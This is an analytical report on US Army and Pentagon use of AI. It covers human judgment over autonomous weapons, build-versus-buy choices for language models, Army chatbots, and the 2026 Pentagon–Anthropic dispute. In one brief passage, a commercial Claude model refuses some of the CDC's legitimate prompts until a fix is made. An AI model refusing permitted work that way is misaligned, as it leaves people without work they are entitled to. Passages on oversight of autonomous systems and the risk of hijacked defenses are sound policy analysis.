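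The headline of TechRadar's *The US Army wants to use more AI in its everyday operations* continues "but not for combat", which is a larger misunderstanding of the same speech. The article quotes nothing from Bang that supports that distinction, and he doesn't separate everyday work from combat in the other two accounts either. His risk framework, #DefendAI, had a tier for weapons, and that October he spoke of making a risk-based decision to put an outside algorithm on a closed system, on a business system, or "into a weapon system".

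The headline better describes the LLM pilots, which were for office work. But when Swanson announced the first pilot, she said the Army was also looking for industry tools that it might add to its vehicles or weapon systems.

### The "art" and the "science"

In an interview with the defense outlet Warrior Maven, Bang gave his fullest account of what he wanted people to keep doing. *Army "100-Day" Plan to Harden AI Against Enemy Attacks* (Osborn, 2024) mixes Bang's answers with a good deal of Osborn's own commentary. Osborn had once worked for ASA(ALT), so he was not a hostile interviewer.

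Bang borrowed a distinction from military leadership between "art" and "science". The science is processing and fusing data, which he wanted AI to speed up. The art is the judgment a commander makes from military experience. To make decisions, he said, "the leaders don't need all the data, they just need some insights." He also wanted algorithms to take over menial tasks and free soldiers for more demanding work.

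The article's statements about keeping humans "in the loop" for lethal force are Osborn's, as are its passages on whether algorithms can replicate intuition, morality and emotion. Osborn writes that Bang called the balance between people and machines critical to questions of "life and death", but he puts quotation marks around many ordinary words, so even that phrase may not be Bang's. Bang demonstrably said only that commanders should make the judgments and that AI should prepare the material for them, and he did not say that a person must approve every shot.

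Osborn also asked about defenses that would act with no human in the loop, for example against incoming missiles or drones. Bang neither endorsed nor rejected them, but he warned that such a system "could easily be repurposed for other unintended reasons" and that, without protection, it would become "a vulnerability that could be taken over".

These dangers need different remedies. Suppose a base has a gun that automatically shoots down small drones. An enemy who breaks into its software could turn it off or point it at friendly aircraft, and better security would make that harder. But the base's own commander could also have vehicles at the gate added to its target list. Security controls wouldn't prevent this, because the commander is an authorized user, so there also has to be a written rule about what the gun is for.

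### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use "human in the loop" as a test. Osborn's article makes the common error of saying that Pentagon doctrine requires a human in the loop whenever the military uses lethal force.

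The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the review. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons therefore had many controls, but no human-in-the-loop rule like the one Bang's office had for its paperwork.

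Some defensive weapons are also exempt from the senior review. They must target equipment, not people, and an operator must be able to step in and stop them. One exemption covers the defense of bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. It already allowed supervised autonomous defenses, without limiting them to non-lethal force, when Osborn imagined that autonomous defenses for purely non-lethal use might "someday emerge."

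The directive also requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. The commander who wanted the drone gun to fire at vehicles would need that approval. This is the kind of rule needed to address Bang's warning, though it works only if people follow it during a war.

The confusion about the loop is understandable because officials themselves talk about humans "in the loop." *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a colonel who told reporters in 2021 that the military had no authority to take humans out of the loop when countering small drones. A separate White House policy from 2024 used the phrase for decisions about nuclear weapons, but neither that policy nor the colonel's statement is a general rule for lethal force.

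A gap that matters more for LLMs is that the directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons. It covers a weapon that finds and ranks targets for its operator, but probably not an LLM that summarizes intelligence for a headquarters staff, even if the staff use the summary to choose targets. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, also sees a regulatory gap in target development, the work that comes before anyone fires.

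The 2023 text applied while Bang was in office, but it may not last. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. According to a letter published by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, he set a 90-day deadline and instructed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. Bang had also wanted to clear obstacles to commercial AI, but more cautiously, and the order extends that aim to the rules for weapons.

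The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make it more definite in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which would require ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, so investigators could find out what the system had shown the operator and why.

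### Whether the commander still decides

Bang's division of labor works only if a machine can choose the "insights" without making part of the decision. Suppose a model reads 400 reports overnight and shows a commander the five it ranks highest. All five concern a building that the enemy uses as a headquarters. Report 212, which she doesn't see, mentions that a clinic moved into the ground floor last month. She is free to reject a strike on the building, but the five reports give her no reason to. Citations like those Swanson promised wouldn't help, because they let a reader check only the sources the model used.

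Annett and Giordano, two researchers at the National Defense University, make this objection in general terms in *Losing the Loop* (2026), arguing that ranking, framing and narrowing information constrain a commander's independent judgment. They add that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, but give no data for this. They also overstate Directive 3000.09, saying it mandates human involvement in every operational use of AI.

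Bang could reasonably reply that commanders have never read everything. Staff officers filter reports too, and they get tired and leave things out. A model that reads all 400 may well miss less than they do. But a commander can ask a major why a report was left out, and she has learned over months which majors to trust. If many headquarters use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of report. The filtering is acceptable if the commander can search the reports the model discarded and someone regularly checks a sample of them for any it should have kept.

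An officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations also needs time to check them. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose a system recommends 100 targets in 100 minutes and five of them are wrong. There is a human in the loop whether the officer catches four of the five errors, which does a great deal of good, or approves all 100 at a minute each, which contributes nothing. The useful number is the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, which the Army could measure by planting known errors in an exercise.

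DiNapoli objects to the phrase for a similar reason. It sets no threshold for how much the human has to do, and whether someone is in the loop depends on which process you mean. In his example of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop, watching, if the process is keeping a safe distance. He wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for targeting, established at several stages from a system's development to its use. This standard is better than counting approvals, although "meaningful" will need as much defining as "appropriate" did.

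An Army general's remarks in October 2025 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell who is making a decision. Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, the acting commander of Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) that "Chat and I are really close lately." DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* reports that he said his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and that he was "trying to build models to help all of us" with individual decisions, including ones that affected his organization and its readiness. It isn't clear whether he meant AI models or ways of thinking.

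Many people took Taylor to mean that a chatbot was helping to command troops. According to The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, Eighth Army replied that he used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions and had only been learning about them. It said he had tried both public tools and LLMs approved by Army headquarters. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed the remark under a heading about AI being no replacement for a commander's staff, or therapist.

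The Army's reply settles who was responsible for the decisions, which nobody had seriously disputed, but it is less informative about how AI influenced them. A general who asks a chatbot for three options and picks one has made the decision himself, but he may never have considered any other options.

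## The case for building, and what Army AI since 2025 shows

The main argument for building AI in-house is control, because whoever trains a model decides how it behaves and when it changes. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the arguments for building as they apply to governments in general, but don't recommend that every government build. Some of them led work on national LLMs in Singapore and Switzerland, so they know what building involves but also have an interest in making it look worthwhile.

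### What the Army could gain by building

A government that owns its model can set the rules for how the model behaves, inspect its logs and decide when to replace it. Lu and colleagues note that the large commercial providers often replace or retire a version within months to about a year. The Army has to test each replacement on the vendor's schedule, whereas with its own model it could choose when to replace and retest.

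An owned model can also run on an isolated network and keep working in a crisis when the vendor can't be reached. A vendor's model can do the same if the vendor agrees to install a copy, so this is mostly an argument against relying on the vendor's servers.

Vendors can raise prices, change a model's performance or suspend the service without warning. By then an agency may have built its work around the product, and switching to another takes time and money.

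The last argument is that people learn to train models by training them and making mistakes. A government that puts this off builds up what Lu and colleagues call "capability debt" and may find it harder to catch up later, even if computing gets cheaper. They suggest modest early investments, such as small training runs and the government's own benchmarks, to keep the option of building open. This is probably the hardest argument for Bang to answer, because his approach relied on checking other people's models, and staff who have never trained one may be worse at that.

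The computing needed to build a model may cost less than people assume, which would weaken the obvious objection to building one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would bring the total to between about $7 million and $22 million. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with a single AI company had a ceiling of $200 million.

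However, that sum leaves out the staff and the data, and V3 dates from 2024. The Army would have to repeat the work every year or so to keep up, while competing for engineers with companies that pay some of them as much as professional athletes. Building can also fail. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. The Army could probably afford to train a foundation model, but keeping a good one current would be much harder.

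The framework's arguments also apply unevenly to the Army. Many concern countries that buy from foreign companies under foreign law, or whose languages commercial models handle badly. The Army buys mostly from American companies and works in English, although commercial models can also handle its acronyms and sensor data badly.

### Where building and adapting overlap

Lu and colleagues describe seven ways for a government to get an LLM. Most of them fit Bang's approach, including one that they count as building:

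| Route | Label in the framework | Fits Bang's approach? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for each use of a model on the vendor's servers | Buy | Yes, but without retraining |
| Pay for a private copy in an approved environment | Buy | Yes, but without retraining |
| License a company's model and fine-tune it in a secure government environment | Hybrid | Yes, closely |
| Connect a purchased model to the government's own documents | Hybrid | Yes |
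| Form a partnership that keeps hardware and data inside the country | Hybrid | Partly |
| Fine-tune an open-weight model | Build | Yes, closely |
| Train a model from scratch | Build | No |

The third route closely resembles Project Linchpin. Lu and colleagues count fine-tuning an open-weight model as building because the government keeps full control of the resulting parameters. Bang would presumably have called it adopting industry's algorithms. So someone who wants the Army to "build" in this sense may agree with Bang about most of what it should do.

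Singapore's experience supports the middle routes, because a government with a strong reason to build still found it more practical to adapt. Its government-funded team trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch, partly to learn how. For the second and third versions, it switched to open models and continued their training on Southeast Asian languages. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 hours of processor time, roughly 1 percent of the 6.4 million hours that Lu and colleagues give for training a Llama 3 model of that size.

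The remaining disagreement is about who holds the parameters. Bang seldom specified this, and it matters a lot when a vendor and its customer are in a dispute.

### Whether Army systems match commercial ones

CamoGPT, the Army's in-house chatbot, runs on open-weight models from Meta, Google and Mistral. About eight people at the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center maintain it. They began work in the fall of 2023 and first deployed it the following spring. It had 75,000 users by August 2025, according to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. It can process unclassified information on one military network and classified on another.

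"Our team does not train LLMs," said Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team. The team wanted to do more work on an Army-specific LLM, which Doyle expected to recognize acronyms much better and to base its recommendations on Army doctrine. Both improvements are plausible, but a glossary might fix many of the acronym errors without any training.

CamoGPT shows that a small team can offer commercial developers' models on a classified network without a vendor running the service. Its popularity is weaker evidence of quality, since people may use it because it's the chatbot they're allowed to use. Comanse, a contractor writing for the Army's acquisition magazine, gives no accuracy figures.

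COA-GPT is an experimental planning tool from the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, named for "course of action", the military term for a possible plan. Leaders can draw on a shared map to show what they want, and the tool generates options for them to compare. The laboratory took it to a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, on July 17–29, 2026. In *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory said the tool could cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

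That announcement came out during the exercise and contains no test results. The "seconds" figure covers only the time to produce a plan, and a staff still has to check whether the plan would work. The laboratory doesn't name the underlying model but says researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. The laboratory may have built the planning software itself and taken the model from a company, which would fit Bang's approach.

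The evidence for commercial models on military work is also anecdotal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that users of Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. But he was defending a decision to drop Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which reports his comments, also quotes an anonymous official who preferred to work at home, where they could use a personal subscription to Anthropic's Claude to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

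The official blamed the way the Pentagon had set up its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil. The platform wasn't connected to the official's inbox, and it had no way for other software to call the models or for users to build agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. Some staff may have had better access, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors to build agents that July. Still, a mediocre model connected to an officer's files could easily be more useful than a better one available only in a browser window.

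Neither Army account compares its system with a commercial one on the same tasks or describes a model retrained on Army data, so the accounts don't show whether adaptation works as well as Bang expected.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was one of four AI developers with Pentagon contracts that year. Military users already had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

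That fall, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave it three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He formally made the designation on March 3.

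The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the military may do and that a contractor should not have a veto over operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a vendor's approval. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and he wrote that the company might disable or alter a model during fighting.

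Anthropic says Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had never tried to limit particular operations. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question and offered to help it move to another vendor.

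Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

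The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation made under the second, broader law. In April it refused to suspend that designation during the case, citing the risk of judges managing the supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

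The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

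The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The second designation remained in force.

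### What a vendor can control

According to evidence the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the military. The company also couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no technical means to enforce the two prohibitions in its contract. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his next statement to the court, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates.

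A delivered model doesn't change, so Anthropic's real control is over the next version, which it has to train. The appeals court's majority considered this control enough to justify the designation, since the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon tests each new version and could reject a bad one, but it would then be left with the old one.

A model's training can also limit its use, even if no contract clause does. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix.

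These facts weaken the case for building if the vendor delivers a copy of its model, which keeps working whatever the vendor thinks of the Army, but not if the vendor runs the model on its own servers. An open-weight model gives the Army more control than either, because the Army can retrain it without asking anyone.

In this case the government withdrew the model. By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, and Michael expected to finish that month. He told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading company changes so often. This supports Project Linchpin's principle of replaceability. But the switch took about half a year, and Michael gave no figures for its cost or any loss of quality.

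The government has also tried to stop vendors from withdrawing models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. Such a rule can protect the models soldiers already use, but it doesn't give vendors a reason to offer newer ones.

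The designation could make companies more reluctant to sell to the military. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Henderson warned that a replacement vendor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Bang, by contrast, had replaced the AI bill of materials with something less threatening. So far the Pentagon has not run short of suppliers. ChatGPT and Grok had joined GenAI.mil by the end of August.

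### Running out of tokens

LLMs process text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. Vendors usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Suppose an officer asks a model ten questions about a 15,000-word report, which is about 20,000 tokens. If the system sends the whole report again with each question, the officer uses more than 200,000 tokens to get perhaps two pages of answers.

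In 2026 the Army announced unrestricted access to generative AI, drawing on a shared pool of tokens. The pool was empty by mid-June, and the Army restored limits within weeks of lifting them. This account comes from an internal email, which IBTimes UK reported on July 22 in *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* (2026).

The shortage shows that many staff wanted the tools, but not how much of their use was worthwhile. It also looks like a budgeting mistake, because the Army had offered unlimited use of something it bought in limited amounts.

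Owning a model would not solve this problem. The Army would stop paying by the token, but it would need enough processors for the busiest hour, or users would have to wait. According to Lu and colleagues, a private copy can be cheaper than paying per token if use is heavy and steady, but more expensive if use is light. The Army could send routine questions to an open-weight model on its own machines, as CamoGPT already does, and save the paid tokens for harder work.

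### What follows Bang's approach

All the main decisions about these systems since early 2025 came after Bang left, and the Pentagon, rather than the Army, made many of them. The decisions may be consistent with his argument, but that doesn't mean he caused them.

The Army's Enterprise LLM Workspace and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil follow the first half of his approach, since they give staff commercial models instead of waiting for the military to train its own. The 2025 contracts do the same on a larger scale. Using several vendors also fits his approach, although the Pentagon was late to do this for classified work. Removing Anthropic fits less well, because it resulted from a dispute over terms rather than from finding a better model.

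The second half of his approach, retraining on Army data, is harder to find. Anthropic itself made Claude Gov, and CamoGPT's team runs open-weight models without modifying them. The team also wants an Army-specific LLM, which would come closer to Bang's idea if it started from an existing model.
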